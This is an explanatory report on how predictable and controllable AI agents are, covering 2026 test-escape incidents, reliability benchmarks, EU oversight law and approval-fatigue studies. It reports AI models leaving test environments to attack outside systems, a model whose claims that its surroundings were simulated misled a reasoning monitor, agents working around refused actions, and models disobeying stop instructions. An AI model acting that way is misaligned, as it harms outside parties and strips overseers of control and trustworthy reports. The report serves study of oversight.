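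The earliest of these three incidents happened in April. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test, which prompted Anthropic to start searching its records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, found the three incidents on 24 July, and notified the organisations it could reach on 27 July. The incidents therefore went undetected for up to three months, although Anthropic found them within a day of starting to look. The search also missed some records, and according to Anthropic's September assessment, the company didn't find a fourth incident, from January, until August.

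People had relaxed other precautions because they trusted the bounded prediction that nothing could get out. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public versions, no one monitored the tests as they ran, and the instructions didn't limit where a model could search. A false bounded prediction can therefore do more damage than having none, so someone has to test the boundary itself. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped.

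Anthropic's staff had plenty of time to intervene. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, with no human messages during them. Mythos 5 settled on its plan within its first 70 actions and published the software around action 1,400 of nearly 1,900. If the actions took roughly equal time, someone reading its reasoning would have had at least seven hours to stop it. Unlike Knight's staff, who saw the problem but couldn't stop it, Anthropic's staff could have ended a run but weren't monitoring it.

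Ending a run is also different from instructing the model to stay within limits. In the September assessment, Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. An overseer who relies on instructions may have to keep repeating them, while cutting the connection works regardless of how the model reasons. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort the task.

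The models' behaviour was also hard to predict. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misconduct this serious. One internal research model ended its attack after identifying the target as real, and in July Anthropic described this as grounds for cautious optimism. But when Anthropic later replayed the run, the model usually continued the attack, so the first outcome was a poor guide to its later behaviour.

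Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. These explanations are compatible. Anthropic believes a properly closed network would have prevented the incidents, but a model should behave well even when the network is open. Unlike the NTSB or the SEC, Anthropic was investigating its own conduct, but it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

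There was no veto over the models' actions when the incidents occurred. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automated one that Anthropic added later. A classifier blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In tests on the incidents, Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. Night staff who rely on a log that the agent writes can be misled in the same way.

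Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers less serious cases. In one, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a tip about an unsolved homicide and submitted it through a Philadelphia police website. It had been told to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions barred it from logging in, making purchases and several other things, but they "did not rule out form submissions", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes from the report. A list of forbidden actions protects people only from the actions someone thought to include. In another case, a model should have stopped before submitting forms on a government website, but it submitted them.

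Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026). The police then found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The public repository's security systems had removed Mythos 5's software within about an hour. In both cases, outsiders' filters limited the harm long before the developer knew about it. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works reliably.

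### Why accidents are a biased sample

Accident investigations cover only cases where control failed, so they can't show how often each kind of control succeeds. Suppose 1,000 companies rely on stop buttons and ten of them have accidents, while ten companies rely on forecasts and five have accidents. Someone who read only the accident reports would find twice as many stop-button failures as forecast failures, although the forecasts failed 50 times as often.

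The bias is worst for prediction. If people had accurately predicted one of these accidents, they would probably have prevented it, and there would be nothing to investigate. Almost every accident report will therefore contain a wrong forecast, so finding one is weak evidence that forecasts are generally useless.

Successful vetoes leave fewer records than accidents do. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, but the public learned of this only years later. The Patriot also engaged real missiles that month, largely with success, so its record is better than its two shootdowns of allied aircraft suggest.

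Anthropic's July report is unusual in giving the total number of runs reviewed. Of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, six were involved in the three incidents, or about one in 23,500. The rate may be much higher among runs where the connection was actually open. The October report gives no comparable figures, as Rijo points out.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Leaving 97 e-mails unread was more understandable if Knight's systems sent dozens of harmless messages every morning.

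Accident reports are better evidence of how an existing safeguard can fail. The column on intervention is the most informative because the obstacle to intervening differed from case to case.

| Case | Outcome predictability | Ability to intervene | Ability to veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Failed: the criteria for missiles also fitted an aircraft | Practically none after launch | Present, but the crew had little reason to doubt the computer |
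| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Failed: the system reported a missile that wasn't there | Practically none after launch | Lost when the launchers became ready in automatic mode |
| Uber car, 2018 | Failed for this pedestrian, though Uber expected errors | Present, but the operator wasn't watching | None |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Failed: one server ran old code | Staff noticed, but had no procedure for halting the router | None over orders, and no second check of the installation |
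| Claude cybersecurity tests, 2026 | Failed: the test environment was open to the internet | Hours available, but nobody was monitoring | None |
| False police tip, 2026 | Failed: the instructions didn't cover forms | Nobody stopped it before submission | None |

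## Tests of how predictable AI agents are

Tests can show how often forecasts are right, unlike accident reports, because researchers count successes as well as failures. The tests mostly measure whether repeated runs give the same result, whether small changes in wording or setting alter it, whether an agent's stated confidence matches its record, and whether anyone can forecast success on tasks the agent hasn't tried.

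### Agreement between repeated runs

If an agent succeeds on a job 80% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds is 99.2%, but the chance that all three succeed is 51.2%. Researchers call these figures pass@3 and pass^3. Pass@3 indicates what an agent can do, but a company that runs the job every night needs a high pass^3.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and working with files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which the agent does customer service for an airline. Accuracy rose much faster over that period than overall reliability, which they calculated as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and small models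 were often at least as consistent as large ones.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was one of the newest models in the study. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives it an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.83. The model ran each of 26 tasks five times, so the consistency score means about five to seven tasks succeeded on some runs and failed on others.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which gave far more consistent results in a September test. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran it five times on each of 50 computer tasks. It solved 42 of them every time, two of them four times out of five, and six never. Rabanser and colleagues' formula would put its outcome consistency at 0.97. The steps varied more than the results. For example, Astra cleaned up a list of film titles correctly in all five runs, but needed seven batches of actions in one run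 and two in another. The tasks took only about 90 seconds on average and weren't the ones GPT-5.5 faced, so the difference between the two scores isn't a direct measure of progress.

Other recent tests found less agreement between repeated runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks with several models, and the share of tasks whose scores varied ranged from 18% for GPT-Sol to 46% for Sonnet. In a set of 87 tasks, Sonnet passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time.

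An average can be steady even when the individual results aren't. *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, five times. The model's overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others.

Many published scores for the strongest models don't measure repeatability. Claude Opus 5.5 solved about 35% of the 210 data tasks in *Argo-Bench* (2026), but it had only one attempt at each, so the result doesn't show whether it would solve the same tasks again. Repeating tests is also expensive. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation for coding agents in which it takes about nine runs of a 500-task benchmark to detect a two-point improvement, and about 36 to detect a one-point improvement.

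### Changes in wording and setting

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy after a change by its accuracy before, capped at 1. If an agent correctly handles 80 of 100 requests to "cancel my subscription" but only 60 when customers write "end my plan", it scores 0.75. Most models lost little accuracy when tool calls failed or data fields were renamed. Rewording the instructions affected some models much more than others, and GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy from it on τ-bench.

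A messier setting can affect an agent's performance more than new wording does. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked models from six companies 41 questions about financial documents, first giving them only the documents they needed and then mixing those with many irrelevant ones. Every model did worse with the full folder, by between 4 and 18 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 85% to 68%, a robustness of 0.79. The exact figures are uncertain because the test was small and Sánchez found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong. But a company that tests its agent on a tidy copy of its files should expect the test to overestimate how well the agent will do with the real ones.

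### Stated confidence

Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on each of two jobs that succeed, and 60% and 95% on two that fail. Its average confidence is 84% and its success rate is 50%, so it is poorly calibrated. To measure discrimination, researchers pair every success with every failure and count how often the success had the higher confidence. Here that happens in two of the four pairs, so the score is 0.5, no better than guessing.

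Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5's stated confidence was off by 11 points on average, and its discrimination was 0.72.

Results for GPT-5.6-sol, a later OpenAI model, show why discrimination matters. When Sánchez gave it only the relevant documents, it reported at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers, and 83% were right. A reviewer could correct for the overconfidence by subtracting 15 points from each confidence rating, but still wouldn't know which answers to check. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely, and its most confident answers were right about as often as it predicted.

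Agents also tend to overrate work they have just finished. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent predicted a 77% success rate, but its actual rate was 22%. Asking agents to look for bugs in the work, instead of asking whether it was right, tended to produce the best calibration. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut found that several leading models of the time became more overconfident as they progressed through a task. The models' decisions about which tasks to attempt were roughly rational given their own estimates, so their poor decisions resulted from inaccurate estimates.

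### Forecasts for new tasks

An overseer can also forecast success without asking the agent. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate tasks on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science. A model's ability on a scale is the level of difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. In an example with four scales, they predict that a model will fail because the task demands 4 on a scale where the model's ability is 2, even though its ability exceeds the demand on the other three.

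Researchers rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and trained a simple statistical program to predict which ones each of 15 models would answer correctly. The program's discrimination, meaning how well it separated questions a model would get right from those it would get wrong, averaged 0.84 on kinds of task it had seen before, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A forecaster who knew only a model's average accuracy would score 0.5, since they would give every question the same forecast.

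These are good results, but they mostly concern question answering, and the newest models tested were from the same generation as OpenAI's o1. Forecasts for o1, the most accurate of the 15, also dropped more than most on new benchmarks, from 0.85 to 0.71. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) extends this kind of forecasting to coding agents. It treats the model and the software around it as separate features, so it can forecast results for untested combinations of the two.

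Some impressive figures in this field describe past results rather than forecast new ones. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports a discrimination of 0.937 for a formula based on an agent's ability and a task's difficulty. That number measures how well the formula fits results the researchers already had.

### Whether errors become more random

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's error into bias, which repeats from run to run, and variance, which changes between runs. Suppose an agent misjudges the same 40 of 400 files every night. All of its error is bias, and the company can protect those 40 files. If the agent instead has a 10% chance of misjudging each file, it still averages 40 mistakes a night, but the company can't know in advance which files to protect. A file with error probability *p* contributes *p*² to the squared bias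 and *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, so 90% of the error in this second case is variance.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This could be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the larger models tended to make less consistent errors, but the trend was unclear.

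Those models are now old, and the finding may not hold for newer ones. In the five runs of GPT-6 Astra, nearly all the failures came from the six tasks it never solved, and by the same calculation, variance accounts for only about 5% of its error. The tasks were short, so this doesn't refute Hägele and colleagues, but a company shouldn't assume that a new model's failures are random without checking.

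Averaging several attempts reduces variance. Averaging 32 answers to a multiple-choice question, for example, cuts the variance to about a thirty-second of its original size. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is impractical for agents acting in the world, because they usually can't return to the starting point and try again.

### A hundred steps at 99%

If each step of a 100-step task goes as forecast with probability 0.99, and errors are independent, the whole task goes as forecast with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. This result depends heavily on its assumptions, though people often use it to argue that long tasks must be unpredictable.

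| Assumption | Chance that a 100-step task ends as forecast |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, none repaired | 37% |
| The agent repairs half of its errors | 61% |
| The agent repairs 90% of its errors | 90% |
| It repairs 90%, but spoils 0.2% of the correct steps | 74% |
| All the errors occur in the same 1% of tasks | 99% |

Repairing errors makes an agent's results more predictable, but not its steps. An agent that repairs 90% of its errors still departs from the forecast at some step in 63% of tasks, and an overseer who watches each command will see many surprises that don't affect the result. The calculation also assumes that every error can be repaired, which isn't true if one of the 100 steps permanently deletes a database.

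When an agent's errors are correlated, it may complete more or fewer tasks without error than if they were independent. Suppose each task has 100 steps and the agent gets 99% of steps right overall. If it misunderstands one task in 100 and gets every step of that task wrong, but makes no other errors, it completes 99% of tasks perfectly. If it instead makes exactly one error in every task, at a random step, it completes none perfectly. A 99% success rate per step is therefore compatible with a success rate of anywhere from 0% to 99% on whole tasks, and only tests of whole tasks can narrow that range.

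An agent's results on repeated attempts at the same whole task are often strongly correlated. *Unsatz* (2026) tested DeepSeek and Gemini agents on 80 scientific discovery problems. In later attempts, the agents succeeded on 70% of the problems they had solved the first time and 6% of those they had failed, compared with 20% overall. One trial run on the actual job may therefore predict success better than an average over many other jobs.

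Correlated errors make one agent less useful as a check on another. If two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4%. Sánchez found that models from different companies tended to fail on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.43 under the original grading and 0.21 under a provisional correction. With those correlations, the two models would both be wrong on about 11% or 7% of questions, respectively.

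### Estimating rare harm

A forecast of 90% success doesn't show how harmful the other 10% will be. It would be equally accurate whether the agent left a report unfinished or wiped the customer records. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

Even a separate safety score can fail to distinguish frequent, milder violations from rarer, more severe ones. The score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, where a severity of 1 is the worst. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 on τ-bench, where it broke a rule in 6.4% of cases with an average severity of 0.6. An agent that broke rules in just under 4% of cases, always with the worst possible severity, would score the same.

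Running an agent repeatedly is a slow way to find rare failures. Ruling out a disaster rate above one in 10,000, with 95% confidence, takes about 30,000 jobs without a disaster. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if a billion people run agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times. OpenAI simulates real use to estimate how common behaviours are, but according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), this becomes less precise when a behaviour is rare enough. Searching for prompts that cause the worst behaviour finds extreme failures, but doesn't measure how often they would occur.

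Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to forecast the risk of harmful answers once a model is deployed. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, even if it never does so in the test. They take the ten queries with the highest probabilities, plot them on a scale where theory predicts a straight line, and extend the fitted line to the number of queries expected in real use. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

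An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten can distinguish a risk of one in 100 from one in a million, but not one in 10,000 from one in 1,000. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones. An agent that moves from drafting invoices to paying them will meet situations that the test didn't sample.

Another method makes harmful answers more common, then corrects for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer one time in five, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to produce each of those answers. The original's rate is then 0.2 divided by 2,000, or one in 10,000. The method can estimate rates of about that size from 500 samples, in which ordinary sampling would probably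 find no harmful answers.

Both methods require someone to define the harmful behaviour first. That is feasible when the behaviour is giving instructions to make a poison, but much harder for an agent with a web browser. Few people would have thought to include sending the police a false tip before Claude Haiku 4.5 did it.

### What a test could certify

Even very consistent test results give limited assurance about a single job. GPT-6 Astra solved 42 tasks five times out of five, but at the usual 95% confidence level, five successes in a row on a task show only that the success rate on that task is above about 55%. Showing that it is above 99% takes 299 successes in a row. That many trials are practical for a job that a company runs every night and can rehearse on a copy of its data, but hardly for a job it will run once.

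A tester could reasonably certify the agent that clears the company's storage with a statement like "In 299 rehearsals on copies of recent folders, this version removed only unused files. On similar folders, it will probably make a mistake less than 1% of the time." The certificate would cover one model with one set of instructions and tools, and it would lapse if any of them changed. The rehearsals must also closely resemble real work. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that some file paths in the GAIA tests revealed the benchmark's name to the agents, and that agents often went straight to online copies of the answers.

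A mistake rate below 1% still allows three or four bad nights a year, and the rehearsals can't show how bad they would be. The company can limit the damage by restricting the agent to one folder and having someone try to break through the restriction. The worst outcome is then the loss of that folder, and the company can estimate its cost in advance. If the agent had open internet access, a company's payment details and a new task every day, it might succeed just as often, but no existing test could establish a comparable limit on the damage.

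## Approval and interruption of AI agents in daily use

An agent that passes its trial runs may still fail a few times a year. Companies usually count on a person to catch the mistakes, and so do lawmakers. The best-known rule on human oversight is in the European Union's AI Act and will apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

### What Article 14 requires

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. "As appropriate and proportionate", the overseers must be able to:

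- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it, including for "unexpected performance"
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

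Under the Article, an overseer can disregard an output, which is close to a veto, or intervene with a stop button. The overseer can also reverse an output, so a 30-day undo might count towards compliance. Nobody has to forecast what the system will do, though an overseer needs some expectation of its behaviour to recognise unexpected performance.

The Article requires approval before action only when a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must then separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there are exceptions for policing, migration and asylum.

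None of these duties applies yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU published an amending regulation on 24 July. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* lists the amended start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that clears a company's storage probably isn't high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to it even after those dates.

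The duty to make overseers aware of over-reliance is the weakest of the five. A warning won't help much if the reviewer still has 400 requests to get through. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on the provider and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance.

### Whether required oversight protects flawed systems

Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. The policies also make flawed systems look acceptable, because an agency can point to the person in charge and blame that person when something goes wrong.

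A 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen supports the claim about ability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that participants made pretrial decisions from a case file, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them.

The claim about blame also applies easily to agents. If an agent asks permission 400 times and a tired user approves every request, the developer can say that the user authorised any resulting loss. Verfassungsblog (2025) similarly argues that EU technology law risks providing the appearance of oversight without the substance.

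Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reply that the evidence is mixed and that people do sometimes catch a machine's errors. They hold that overseers can reliably reduce risk if they have the power to change the result, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and attention, and the intention to do the job properly. A stop button provides only the power to change the result. Overseers lack control over their attention if the work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

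One design gives people fewer and better decisions to make. A program proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a stated probability. If the set has one answer, the program acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks this produced more accurate decisions than letting people choose freely. The person gets a bounded prediction, with a known limit on the chance that the right answer was left out, and uses judgement only to choose within it.

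Under Green's proposal, which doesn't remove people either, agencies would have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would then have to approve it. The conditions Sterz and colleagues set out are a good list of what an agency would need to prove, so their paper doesn't refute Green's proposal.

### Approving, setting limits and watching

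Most agent products let a person approve actions one at a time, set limits before the agent starts, and interrupt it while it runs if something looks wrong.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally required approval by default for every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Approval prompts vary in how much information they give the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some that offer only a choice of whether to allow an action, with no context, and others that explain the risk. With some agents, such as Devin, the user approves a whole plan.

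OpenAI's Codex relies more on limits. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a sandbox, a closed-off environment that controls where the agent can write files and whether it can reach the internet. Codex has to ask before it does anything outside the sandbox. The user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. A user who chooses the second option gives up the chance to veto later actions of that type and relies instead on a prediction that they will be fine too.

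Both companies now let software answer many of these requests. Codex can send them to a second agent. Claude Code has an "auto mode", in which a program called a classifier blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as the default on several plans from August. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

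### How often people approve and interrupt

Claude Code's users approve nearly all permission requests. Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026) quotes Anthropic's March figure of 93%, and Anthropic gave 97% in August. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They may reject a plan only because they prefer a different design, not because it is dangerous. Still, the figure suggests that people are willing to refuse when a request concerns something they have an opinion about.

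The best-known figures on interruption come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Its data on automatic approval cover people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. According to Learn Anthropic's unofficial summary, also titled *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, new users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work an agent does between two messages from its user.

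These two trends are consistent. Users who approve every action have little need to interrupt because they can refuse, but once they stop approving, they have to watch instead. Longer turns could also raise the interruption rate without anyone watching more closely. If an experienced user's turns last twice as long and the chance of an interruption in each stretch of work stays the same, the share of turns interrupted rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%.

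The longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the February study, includes Anthropic's caveat that the default settings required manual approval, so part of the increase may come from users adjusting the product to suit their preferences as they got to know it.

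Many users also set permission rules that restrict agents very little. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover any Python program, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had the same Python rule.

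In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 9,280 ran inside the agent's sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. With automatic review, a second agent refused seven of them. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases, and the other three reached a person.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from outside the companies, using public records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Over seven months in 2025, the 400 people it followed wrote 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. The approval rate for changes written by people didn't rise over the same months.

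Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than earned trust, because reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would approve more but inspect as closely as before. This argument is weaker than it looks, because better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on, and reviewers tend to write fewer comments on changes they accept. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the code improved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up, suggests that the shift may be too small to show in the wording of reviewers' comments.

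### What approval records leave out

A reviewer who refuses 12 of 400 requests has an approval rate of 97%, whether those 12 include every harmful request or none. An approval log also doesn't show whether the reviewer read the requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

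The time a person takes to respond is not a much better sign of thought. The GitHub reviewers took a median of 3.9 hours to respond in the earlier half of their reviews and 13.5 hours in the later half, probably because the changes waited longer in a queue. Interruptions are also ambiguous, since the user may have caught an error, changed their mind or lost patience.

In a better test, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

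Anthropic was testing its own product, and it doesn't say how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this experiment. That matters because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose by approving. But the low stakes don't explain why people caught fewer commands as the session went on, since the stakes didn't change.

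Adding human review to the classifier would have helped very little. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users choose their own settings and may keep manual approval for their riskiest work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

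Some approval requests contain too little information for even an attentive user to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. Of those 105, the user had allowed everything in advance in 80 and the request was uninformative in 31, with some overlap. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but the file can contain any instructions.

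### Four harmful requests among 400

Suppose 4 of the 400 deletions the storage agent proposes are harmful, and the reviewer has a 70% chance of catching each one. On average, 1.2 harmful deletions go through. If the catches are independent, the chance of catching all four is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. To raise that to 95%, the reviewer would need an almost 99% chance of catching each one.

Anthropic's experiment suggests that 0.7 is generous.

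| Chance of catching each harmful request | Catches all four | Catches at least one | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (testers after 50 or more requests) | Practically 0% | 19% | 3.8 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 0.03% | 44% | 3.5 |
| 70% (the example) | 24% | 99% | 1.2 |
| 89% (auto mode) | 63% | Over 99.9% | 0.4 |

Harmful storage requests may be harder to catch than these figures imply, because the commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous, while a file that someone still needs can look like any other. The chance of catching all four harmful requests also depends on whether the reviewer's misses are independent. A reviewer who is fully alert on 70% of nights and asleep on the rest also catches 70% of harmful requests overall, but catches all four on 70% of nights.

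A veto is far more useful to a reviewer who can also stop the whole job. Suppose the reviewer halts everything at the first harmful request they notice, and someone then checks the remaining files properly. The company loses no files if the reviewer catches the first harmful request, which happens 70% of the time. A reviewer who only refuses that request and carries on saves all four files just 24% of the time. Halting also reduces the average loss from 1.2 files to about 0.4.

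Another option is to review only the deletions that the company can't undo. Suppose it can restore 360 of the 400 files for 30 days, and two of the four harmful requests are among the other 40. At twenty seconds each, reading 40 requests takes about 13 minutes instead of two and a quarter hours. A reviewer who still catches each harmful request with probability 0.7 has a 49% chance of catching both of these, the same as if they had read all 400. If the shorter list helps them concentrate and catch each with probability 0.9, the chance rises to 81%. The other two harmful deletions will go ahead, so someone has to notice them within 30 days to restore the files.

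*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated reviewers who become more likely to approve an attack with each request they see. Showing them fewer requests helped only if the remaining requests were the ones that mattered. The paper assumes the rate at which reviewers tire, but the choice of requests also matters in the storage job. If whoever sorts the requests mislabels one in ten irreversible deletions as reversible, the 81% falls to 66%.

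It is unclear how many approval requests would be left. Learn Anthropic puts the share of agents' actions that are irreversible at 0.8%, but Waghmare and Sufi found very few tools whose effects a user could undo exactly. Much of what agents do falls between those standards, such as sending a colleague the wrong figures, which a later message can correct but not exactly undo.

### When an agent finds another way

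Refusing an agent's request blocks one action, but the agent may reach the same result by other means. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent carried on with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary they had tried to set.

Developers count some of these workarounds as successes. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals. Whether a workaround is acceptable depends on what the person meant to refuse. If a user refuses a command because it would delete a folder, moving the folder to a backup is acceptable, but deleting its files one at a time is not.

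An agent may also reach a forbidden result without needing approval. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, an attack that split a payment into small pieces always succeeded when the system had no limit on the total, and never when it had one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes approval prompts that organise an agent's earlier steps by their combined consequences instead of listing them in order. The reviewer could then see, for example, that the tenth small payment completes a large one.

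Stopping the agent avoids this problem if the agent complies. In tests, models usually obey an instruction to stop, but they sometimes disobey, particularly when stopping would leave a task unfinished. The theory of corrigibility explains why a capable agent might resist being stopped, so a company should also be able to cut off the agent's access from outside.

### Intervenability and the problem of many agents

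An overseer often wants to change what a system is doing without stopping it entirely. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2025) argues that designers should let people temporarily change what an automated system does, after which it resumes by itself. Herrmann's example is a self-parking car. The driver might pause it while preschoolers walk past, take the wheel to keep it off the ground around a tree, or tell it to turn a little earlier than usual.

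To support this, the interface has to show the relevant parts of the process and the possible interventions, and let the person start, finish or revise an intervention quickly. Each change expires, so nobody has to remember to switch the system back.

If staff learn at 2 a.m. that that night's folder contains the payroll, this design would let them exclude those files and let the agent finish the rest. With only a stop button, they would have to abandon the whole job to protect the payroll. Because the exclusion expires, the payroll is exposed again the next night unless someone permanently changes the agent's settings. Herrmann treats such a permanent change as a separate step, reconfiguration, and says that a system that needs routine intervention should be reconfigured or replaced.

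Intervening well also requires some prediction. Herrmann thinks the driver should know whether the car is failing to respond to the tree because a camera is dirty or because it can't interpret the camera images. A driver who doesn't know this can still take the wheel but can't tell whether a smaller correction would work.

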